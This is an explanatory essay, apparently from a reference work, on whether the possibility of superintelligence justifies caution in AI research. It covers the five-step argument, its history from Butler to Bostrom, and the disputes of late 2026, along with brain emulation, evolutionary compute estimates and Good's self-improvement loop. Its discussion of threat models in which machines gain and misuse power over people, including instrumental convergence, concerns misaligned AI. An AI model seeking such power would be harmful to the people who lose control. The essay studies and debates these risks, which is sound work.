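# Whether the possibility of superintelligence justifies caution in AI research

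## What is the argument from possible superintelligence to caution?

The argument from possible superintelligence concerns the long-term danger of artificial intelligence (AI). It starts from the fact that human intelligence runs on ordinary matter, the cells of the brain. If matter in that arrangement can think, people may one day arrange other matter so that it thinks as well, or better. Machines that thought much better than people could gain power over them and use it in ways that ruin or kill them. AI researchers should therefore proceed with caution. Philosophers, computer scientists and, lately, the heads of AI companies have defended versions of this argument, and others in the same professions reject it.

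Taken apart, the argument has five steps:

1. Machines could match human intelligence.
2. Machines could go on to exceed it greatly.
3. Such machines could gain power over people.
4. They could use that power to people's harm.
5. This risk outweighs the cost of caution.

The first four steps concern what could happen, and each builds on the one before it. The fifth is a judgement about what to do, and someone can reject it while accepting the other four.

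### The terms

Human-level AI is a system at least as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks that matter. A petition to halt its development, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, uses a similar definition. The philosopher David Chalmers sets a higher bar in *The Singularity* (2010), where a superintelligence must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

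All these definitions concern performance, and Chalmers stipulates that intelligence here means only behaviour. The argument therefore does not depend on whether a machine could be conscious or really understand anything, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Everyone could survive such a loss, even in comfort. Caution means any measure that gives up some AI progress to lower risk. Such measures range from funding safety research to prohibiting a technology, so two people who favour caution may agree on very few policies.

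### Which step each critic denies

Chalmers wrote his argument as numbered premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. This worked in part. His paper *The Singularity: A Reply* reports that about seven of the 26 commentaries a journal published on his article were wholeheartedly sceptical, and that only three of those engaged his premises in detail. Numbering the premises is still useful, because critics who sound alike often disagree with different parts of an argument.

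Some deny step 1. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's about the limits of formal systems in mathematics to argue in 1961 that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose used the same theorem to argue that no computer could ever emulate human thought, and Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar conclusion because he held that the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols. Others accept that machines may reach the human level but think they will stop there or not far above it. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, denies step 2, at least as its best-known defenders put it, by arguing that the usual case for a rapid climb to superintelligence rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

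Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to a later step. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says the biggest danger is that a few owners will control the AI through which everyone else gets information. On that view, the people who own the machines gain the power, so he disagrees with step 3. Those who deny step 4 expect that a machine intelligent enough to rule would also be wise or benign. The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated his orthogonality thesis to counter that expectation. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal.

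Critics of step 5 can accept all the other steps. In September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause," because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His claim is about the downsides of caution, and it could be right even if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear.

### Two senses of "could"

The word "could" in the first four steps is ambiguous. Something is possible in principle if the laws of nature do not rule it out, whatever the cost or the time needed. It is a realistic prospect if it is likely enough to be built, by known or foreseeable means, to matter for present decisions. A road bridge across the Atlantic is possible in principle, and engineers understand bridges well, but it is so unlikely to be built that airlines do not plan for it.

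The human brain is an existence proof of human-level intelligence, an actual case which shows that such intelligence is possible in principle. It doesn't show when engineers will build something comparable or how much it will cost, and people who agreed about the principle have been badly wrong about the date. Chalmers lists some of their forecasts. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected a machine far beyond human intelligence by 2000, and in 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected runaway improvement by 2021. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

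Most of the disagreement in 2026 is about what is likely to happen. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News in September that AI systems were nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. News that same month that an unreleased OpenAI model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics gives some reason to doubt Mitchell's judgement, although a system can excel in one field without being competent in most. A yes-or-no question about superintelligence would miss the position of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that AI carries many real risks and is already doing harm, but dismisses extinction by 2030 as a fantasy.

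For caution, the second sense is the one that counts. Nobody should give up a benefit today merely because physics permits a disaster.

### From Butler to Bostrom

The English writer Samuel Butler sent an early version of the argument to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, under the pseudonym Cellarius. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, he described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals or plants, with human use playing the role of natural selection. He argued that people were building their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, which would do for machines what intellect does for humans. He predicted that machines would eventually gain supremacy over the earth.

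Butler thought the machines would probably keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them kindly, because the machines would depend on human beings to feed them, repair them and produce their young. He nonetheless demanded the destruction of every machine. If anyone thought this impossible, he argued, that only proved that the servitude had begun. Readers could not have been certain whether he was joking. Still, he includes step 3 in the letter and goes from there to the most extreme form of caution without step 4. He objects to subjection itself, however mild, and a permanent loss of control over the future counts as an existential catastrophe even if the machines treat people kindly.

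Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, moved the question from machinery in general to machines that think. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a warning that Turing gave in 1951. Turing reasoned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, which takes the argument from step 1 to step 2. He added that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species ought to feel "greatly humbled", so the harm he describes in that passage is mainly to human pride.

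Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, supplied a mechanism for step 2. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers call this recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better.

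Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many who quote the passage, including Chalmers, leave out that proviso. They also tend to omit the paper's opening claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good knew the danger well, and in a 1959 lecture he had named both utopia and the extermination of the human race as possible outcomes. But because he thought the machine was necessary for survival, he saw a reason to hurry in the same idea that now underlies the argument for caution.

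In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the argument in an article in The Independent. They supported steps 1 and 2 by saying that no physical law prevents particles from forming arrangements that compute better than the ones in human brains. This is a claim about what is possible in principle. They also wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. They compared humanity to a civilisation that hears that superior aliens will arrive in a few decades and does nothing to prepare. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the subject. They did not ask for a halt to AI research, and the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) announced the article as a call for more research.

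Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the same year and made the argument systematic. In a review, Brundage (2015) found it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. The outline *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* summarizes its central reasoning in a few linked theses. The first is that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century, because several technical routes lead to it and intelligent systems can speed up their own improvement. The second is that a superintelligence would have the means to bring the earth's resources, including people, under its control. The third is that its final goals could be almost anything. The fourth, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, is that it would probably seek resources whatever its final goals were. From these he infers that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.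 The last two theses were the main addition. Bostrom uses them to try to get from step 3 to step 4 without assuming that the machine is malicious. Butler had skipped this part of the argument, and the newspaper article had left it to the reader.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two different conclusions from this argument. The weak one is that the possibility of superintelligence deserves serious study. The strong one is that governments or companies should slow AI research or stop some of it.

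Chalmers argued for the weak conclusion in 2010, writing that if there is even a small chance of an intelligence explosion, people would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether they can influence the result. Two of his commentators thought the subject a distraction. The AI researcher Drew McDermott would rather people discussed environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a 1% chance within the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about the possibility, which would leave thousands free to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He accepted that their thinking might achieve nothing, but said nobody could judge that without first doing a good deal of it.

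Funding the work of a hundred people costs little by the standards of science, so a reader can doubt each of the first four steps and still accept the weak conclusion. To reject it, a critic has to be nearly certain that at least one step is false, or that study would be useless.

The strong conclusion needs much more support. Its defenders must estimate how likely a catastrophe is at the present pace of research and how likely it would be after a slowdown, because only the difference between the two counts in favour of slowing. Then they must weigh that difference against the harms of a slowdown, such as delayed medicines, lost income or an advantage lost to a rival. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 10% at the present pace. A pause that cut it to 5% might justify very large sacrifices. A pause in one country while a less careful competitor carried on might leave the risk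 at 10% or raise it, and would then justify no sacrifice at all. Chalmers's 1% is enough to settle whether to study the matter, but it settles almost nothing about whether to slow research.

Bostrom argues that superintelligence is dangerous, but he treats whether to slow it down as a separate question, and the outline of his book gives arguments on both sides. The argument for slowing it down rests on a general principle that societies should hold back technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. The argument against is that society will take superintelligence seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that begins early, with primitive tools, will take longer to succeed, so an early start would leave more years to prepare. Whether or not this argument still holds now that the large effort exists, it shows that a person can fully accept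 the danger and still want research to begin sooner.

### The dispute in late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed (Khaleej Times, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Two days after the essay, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems' aims match what people intend, had just put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, in a post quoted by Axios, while LeCun said he had no concern at all. By late November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, was writing that superintelligence "is arriving", and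 Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported new demands in Congress for a pause and a ban.

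## Do the human brain and its evolution show that machines could match us?

Two facts about human intelligence suggest that machines could match it. It runs on a physical organ, and natural selection, a process without foresight, produced that organ. Each fact is the basis of an argument for step 1. The conclusion of both arguments is that people will probably build human-level AI before long, which is a stronger claim than that such AI is possible in principle.

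### The emulation argument

Chalmers bases one argument on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He uses three premises:

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If they emulate it, the result will be AI of at least human level.

"Before long" here means within centuries. The conclusion also applies only if nothing stops people from using the capacity once they have it. A nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research could stop them.

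Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ appears to be one, and he sees no sign that the brain is an exception. The third premise is nearly true by definition, since an emulation that behaves roughly like a person will perform roughly like one.

The second premise is the weakest. Chalmers supports it by saying that a simulation can, in principle, follow microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, which would be enough to emulate any machine. But simulating every particle in a brain might take more resources than any society has, so a practical emulation would have to include only the details that matter to behaviour. Neuroscientists would have to identify those details and then measure them in a real brain. Chalmers relies on the general progress of science to make this possible, and he sees no limit to that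 progress. Still, his impression was that most neuroscientists found the inventor Ray Kurzweil's emulation forecasts too optimistic. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030.

### Objections to emulation

Lucas rejected the first premise. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, while a machine built on the system cannot. Penrose and Dreyfus rejected the second premise, denying that any computer could emulate human thought.

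Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose believes that the brain uses quantum processes that follow no algorithm, but he accepts that these processes are mechanical, so engineers might build a device that uses them too. Dreyfus also accepts that the brain may work mechanically, through simpler processes below the level of symbols, such as those in a network of connected units. Today's leading AI systems consist of such networks.

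Even if the reply to Penrose works, his view would still mean that human-level AI needs hardware that nobody has, and that progress on ordinary computers will stop short of it. But programs on ordinary computers have begun to prove theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove, which is awkward for Penrose because he drew his argument from mathematics. The reply does not work against Lucas, who thought that people surpass machines of every kind. Answering him requires defending the first premise directly.

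The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block attacked the third premise, arguing that even a successful emulation of the brain need not have a mind or be intelligent. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rulebook. Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. Chalmers disagrees with them. He thinks a system that reproduces the brain's internal computational structure also reproduces the important features of its mental life. But his argument here does not depend on that view, because he defines intelligence by behaviour.

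Searle's and Block's objections do not apply to this definition of intelligence as behaviour, because they did not predict that machines would perform worse than humans. The answers from Searle's room, for example, are as good as a native speaker's. Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus did predict worse performance, so their objections still apply.

A dualist who thinks that a nonphysical mind intervenes in the brain and changes what a person does can also deny that any physical copy would behave the same way. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for nonphysical causes of behaviour, and little reason to think that engineers could not imitate their effects if they existed. He does not consider the matter entirely settled. Most neuroscientists would probably give this objection less weight than he does.

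### Evolution and the comparison with flight

The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote an early version by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the situation in 1976 with the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. Moravec thought examples of natural intelligence should likewise give people great confidence that they could achieve the same "in short order".

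The comparison with bird flight supports the view that machines could match the human brain, but not that they will do so soon. People had watched birds throughout human history before anyone built an aeroplane, and nobody could have predicted the date of the first flight by watching them. Birds were also an unreliable guide to design. Many early inventors built machines with flapping wings, but the aeroplanes that succeeded had fixed wings and an engine.

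Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the evolutionary argument. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, which is evidence that workable designs are not very hard to find, so engineers should find one before long by some method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers could find one by letting programs vary, compete and reproduce on fast computers until they had repeated as much selection as it took to evolve intelligence in nature.

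The argument from problem difficulty assumes that engineers can do what evolution did. Evolution had a whole planet of organisms and billions of years, so the argument needs separate evidence that engineers are good at finding clever solutions. Shulman and Bostrom point out that enough such evidence would make the appeal to evolution unnecessary, because engineers that good could also solve problems too hard for evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead assumes that engineers will have enough computing power, and one can try to calculate whether they will. Both versions also assume that human intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce.

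### The selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the existence of human beings does not prove this last assumption. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000, anyone who asks the question will find that it evolved on their own planet, because nobody is around to ask on the others. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain places contain observers.

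The selection effect does not undermine the claim that human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle, since one success in 10^1000 trials is still a success. But it could undermine the inference that such intelligence is a realistic prospect, because if evolution needed that much luck, engineers may need it too.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason with evidence of this kind. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were each picked at random from all existing observers of the relevant kind. Some also accept the self-indication assumption, under which a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which many observers exist.

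Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with an example in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. One of these people knows the set-up but not her room number or how the coin landed. On the self-sampling assumption alone, heads and tails are equally likely. If she adds self-indication, tails is a hundred times more likely, because tails would create a hundred times as many people. She then learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone is in those rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so this favours heads by a factor of a hundred. On self-sampling alone, heads is now a hundred times more likely. If she also accepts self-indication, the two factors cancel and the odds are even.

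Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because every civilisation finds that it evolved. The self-indication assumption instead treats our existence as strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us, our existence multiplies the odds in its favour by 10^1000. Even if other evidence favoured the view that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it evolves easily.

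This is a strong conclusion about biology to draw from almost no biological evidence. The same assumption also implies that anyone who gives some chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Some philosophers accept these consequences, but a case for caution that required accepting them would persuade few other people. It is therefore better to examine the biological record without relying on this assumption.

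### Crows, octopuses and the timing of evolution

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they could have found it nowhere else on the planet. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore useful evidence even under the self-sampling assumption.

Clever animals have evolved from ancestors with simple nervous systems in several lineages on Earth, so this cannot be extremely improbable. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses went on to evolve memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from those of humans about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it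 to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

This evidence covers only the middle stages of the evolution of intelligence. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from shared ancestors, so the origin of nervous systems could still have been a very unlikely event. The last stage could also be hard, since we know of no second species with human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom suggest another explanation, that the first species to reach this level may take over the niche and prevent others from following. They also warn that a crow's brain may work in a way that does not scale up, much as a chess program can beat every human player but can't be adapted to other tasks.

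The timing of human evolution adds a different kind of evidence. Suppose intelligence required several steps in a fixed order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth remains habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a given time is then proportional to that time raised to the power n. Humans appeared with roughly a fifth of the habitable period left, so among planets that complete all the steps, the share that finish this early is about 0.8 to the power n. For seven steps this is 21%, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated. For a hundred steps it is less than one in a billion.

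If this model is roughly right, human intelligence did not depend on a long series of lucky events. Shulman and Bostrom add that probably no more than one hard step fell in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. But the model places no limit on how improbable any one step was, because a lucky civilisation would see much the same timing whether a step normally takes ten billion years or ten trillion. The biological evidence therefore rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, especially after nervous systems appeared.

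### The cost of replaying evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on having enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much by counting the neurons that a simulation of evolution would have to include. They start with 10^19 insects and assume each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. This is generous, since many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. They then multiply by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25.

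Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, the simulation has to run 10^9 times faster than life. With 10^25 neurons to simulate, it must therefore cover 10^34 neuron-seconds of activity every second. The number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second depends on how much detail matters.

| Type of simulation | Operations per neuron, per simulated second | Computing speed needed, in operations per second |
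|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of systems of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple model of each neuron | about 10^3 | about 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic model | about 10^6 | about 10^40 |
| Detailed model of each neuron's parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a mistake, because the same inputs produce 10^34, which is a thousand times larger.

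The correction supports their claim that a century of progress in computing would not be enough. They compare the requirement with Japan's K computer, then the most powerful in the world, which managed 10^16 operations per second. Ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that pace brings about fifteen tenfold gains, which would take a machine like the K computer to roughly 10^31. That is the low end they print, so on that figure a century would be about enough. Reaching the corrected figure of 10^34 would take about 120 years, and reaching 10^44 would take almost 190.

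Engineers could use less computation than a straight replay of evolution. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and say they have no good way to choose among these numbers. The simulated animals would also need a simulated world, which may add to the computation, and a physically exact world would require far too much. The argument cannot support a forecast when the estimated savings vary by a factor of 10^20, and Shulman and Bostrom themselves doubt that this version succeeds.

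### The computing power of one brain

Running a single brain should take far less computation than repeating the evolution of all brains. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) accepts that a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle do what the brain does, and asks how powerful it would have to be. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways to estimate this. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation he did the work for, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain.

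In 2012, the K computer was ten times faster than Carlsmith's estimate requires, but nobody could make it think like a person. If that estimate is right, the hardware existed well before anyone knew what to run on it. In 2010, Chalmers also thought that software was the main bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Modern AI systems acquire their software through training, in which a program adjusts itself over an enormous number of examples. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the world. Her method became known as "biological anchors" because it uses quantities from biology as reference points. One anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up, which at Carlsmith's rate is about 10^24 operations over thirty years (about 10^9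 seconds). Another is the computing done by evolution. Shulman and Bostrom's simulation, at the corrected low end, would use about 3 × 10^41 operations in its one-year run. Cotra's other anchors gave figures in between.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations to produce xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. That is 500 times the estimate for a human upbringing, but about one 600-trillionth of the estimate for evolution. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would have passed the upbringing estimate about four years before Grok 4.

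Someone who trusted the upbringing anchor would therefore have expected human-level AI around 2021, while someone who trusted the evolution anchor would not expect it yet. Estimates that far apart can help organise a forecast but do little to settle it. The training runs themselves are more informative, because they have shown that very capable systems can emerge from a tiny fraction of the computing that evolution may have needed. This may be partly because these systems learn from text written by people, and so start from the products of an intelligence that had to evolve from nothing.

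### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, which a machine could in principle reproduce. They claim to prove that learning from human data cannot achieve this in practice because the task is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow astronomically as the situations to be handled become more complex.

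Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must find a program, no larger than some fixed size, that behaves a little like a person.

The standard is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. A random guess is then human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat this by some margin, which may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is more than negligible.

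To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a known result about a different problem. Someone receives sample questions with their yes-or-no answers and is promised that either some small, efficient program predicts every answer or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. But if Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could apply it to the samples and test the resulting program. She would know the answers were predictable if a program beat chance, and that they weren't if repeated attempts failed. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so it cannot exist.

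Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which look human in casual use but fail rigorous tests.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof, which he explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The reasoning works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from any data that a computer can efficiently generate, including the output of codes designed to be unpredictable. But to imitate people, she needs only a method that works on human behaviour, which is full of structure. For example, people follow the rules of chess when they play it and mostly follow grammar when they write. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn everything, which theorists had known since the 1980s.

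Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that computers can already learn. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to human behaviour, so the same argument would "prove" that computers cannot learn to sort photographs into categories, which they have been doing for years. It would also make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level, which is trivial. Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore not shown that human behaviour is unlearnable, though, as Guerzhoy makes clear, the objection does not prove that it is learnable.

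Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in the same journal as the original paper, but van Rooij and Guest have not changed their minds. In June 2026, Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quoted van Rooij as saying that AI systems can never be trained to reach human-level cognition, however many resources companies use.

The later paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) connects such claims with the history of the brain. If no physical process could feasibly produce a being with human-level language, we need to explain how the Earth produced such beings. Either the Earth was exponentially lucky, and people notice only because of a selection effect, or the task is easier than supposed because P equals NP, contrary to a standard assumption about hard problems. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that no process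 could feasibly make a mind. It has less force against the narrower claim about learning from examples of human behaviour, since evolution had no such examples.

### What present systems show

A finite number of tests cannot refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with complexity. But van Rooij and colleagues also claim that the systems made in practice fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem, which is very hard to believe. A random string of letters would almost never be something a person might have said in reply to a question, but a current chatbot's reply usually is. In the range of situations where people use them, these systems do far better than chance.

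The theorem also does not address step 1, because it concerns imitating human behaviour, while human-level AI has to match what people can accomplish. A machine could solve problems in ways no human would, and make mistakes no human would make, and still perform at least as well as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Rigorous tests that revealed these differences would not show that it lacked the ability.

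Odd mistakes make an AI system's ability harder to judge. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that we should expect even very capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious to people, and that such failures alone do not disprove general intelligence. It also argues that an excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, does not show that a system has broad abilities.

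In 2010 Chalmers listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as routes to human-level AI. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but left the others open, because the brain's existence does not show which route would work, how much it would cost or when it would succeed. Machine learning has since produced the most capable systems, without a working emulation of the human brain or a replay of evolution.

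The brain remains good evidence against the claim that matter cannot support human-level intelligence. Whether machines could realistically match people now depends mainly on how broad the abilities of existing systems are and how quickly the remaining gaps are closing. Researchers can study both directly, just as engineers could study aeroplanes instead of birds after the first powered flights. Someone who still doubts step 1 should be able to name cognitive tasks that typical people can do and that trained machines will continue to fail at, but the record of such predictions gives little reason for confidence in new ones.

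## Could machines go far beyond human intelligence?

Step 2 of the argument is that machines could greatly exceed human intelligence. The brain can't serve as an existence proof for this step, because nobody has ever encountered a mind far beyond the human level. Defenders of step 2 argue that brains have physical limits that don't apply to machines, and that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI. Since the autumn of 2026, they have also been able to cite AI's solutions to mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations.

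### The physical limits on brains

A neuron fires a few hundred times a second at most. A modern processor runs several billion cycles a second, about ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, so a signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine with optical connections could be vastly larger than a brain and still pass signals from end to end as quickly.

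Brains also have to stay small and use little energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, which the body must get from food, and a baby's skull has to fit through its mother's birth canal. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains, and its owners can expand it.

Neurons work in parallel by the billion, and a neuron does much more in one firing than a transistor does in one cycle, so the speed of transistors does not make computers millions of times more intelligent than people. The brain is also very efficient. If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match it, the brain does this on 20 watts, while Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, needs about 700 watts for a similar speed. But natural selection produced the brain under tight limits on speed, size and energy, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if no better design existed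 outside those limits. Chalmers also thinks human processing is unlikely to be close to the limits of physics.

Bostrom also argues that humans are probably near the minimum intelligence needed to build a technological civilisation, because they built one almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they were intelligent enough. He sees no reason to expect that minimum to be near the maximum possible.

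### Copying, and Bostrom's three forms

A person takes twenty years or more to become an expert, and much of that knowledge is lost when they die, but a trained AI system is a file that its owner can copy. Suppose that training Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations, lasted a hundred days. The hardware then performed about 6 × 10^19 operations a second, which would be enough to run nearly 60,000 brains on Carlsmith's estimate. If a company trained a human-level system on such hardware, and each copy needed only as much computation as Carlsmith estimates for a brain, the company would have a workforce of that size on the day training ended. Engineers can also merge what several copies of a network have learned by combining the changes to their internal settings, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words.

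In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or institution. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and also thinks better than one, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees.

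Speed and numbers are the easier forms of superintelligence to believe in, since they need only human-level AI and a lot of hardware. But large groups waste effort on coordination, and 60,000 mediocre physicists might never have found general relativity. Chalmers would not call speed alone intelligence. The label matters little to the argument about danger, because an opponent that can do a century's planning in a week is formidable.

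### Good's feedback loop in numbered premises

Chalmers uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence in his demanding sense. His extension premise is that human-level AI will soon lead to AI+, and his amplification premise is that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. "Soon" means within decades, again provided nothing stops the work.

He defends the extension premise by arguing that people will probably create human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can readily improve to get more intelligent systems. Unlike ordinary human reproduction, machine learning is extendible, because engineers can enlarge the network, add data or improve the learning algorithm. Since 2010 they have repeatedly built better systems in all these ways.

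The amplification premise depends on Good's loop. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If its ability to design intelligent machines is also at least 10% greater than theirs, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. At that rate, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations, assuming it can be measured on such a scale. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

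Faster hardware could shorten the time between generations of machines. In one of his examples, each machine needs two years of work, by its own clock, to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first design takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. Physical limits would stop the process long before infinity, but the argument requires only that those limits be well above the human level.

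### When improvement speeds up and when it slows down

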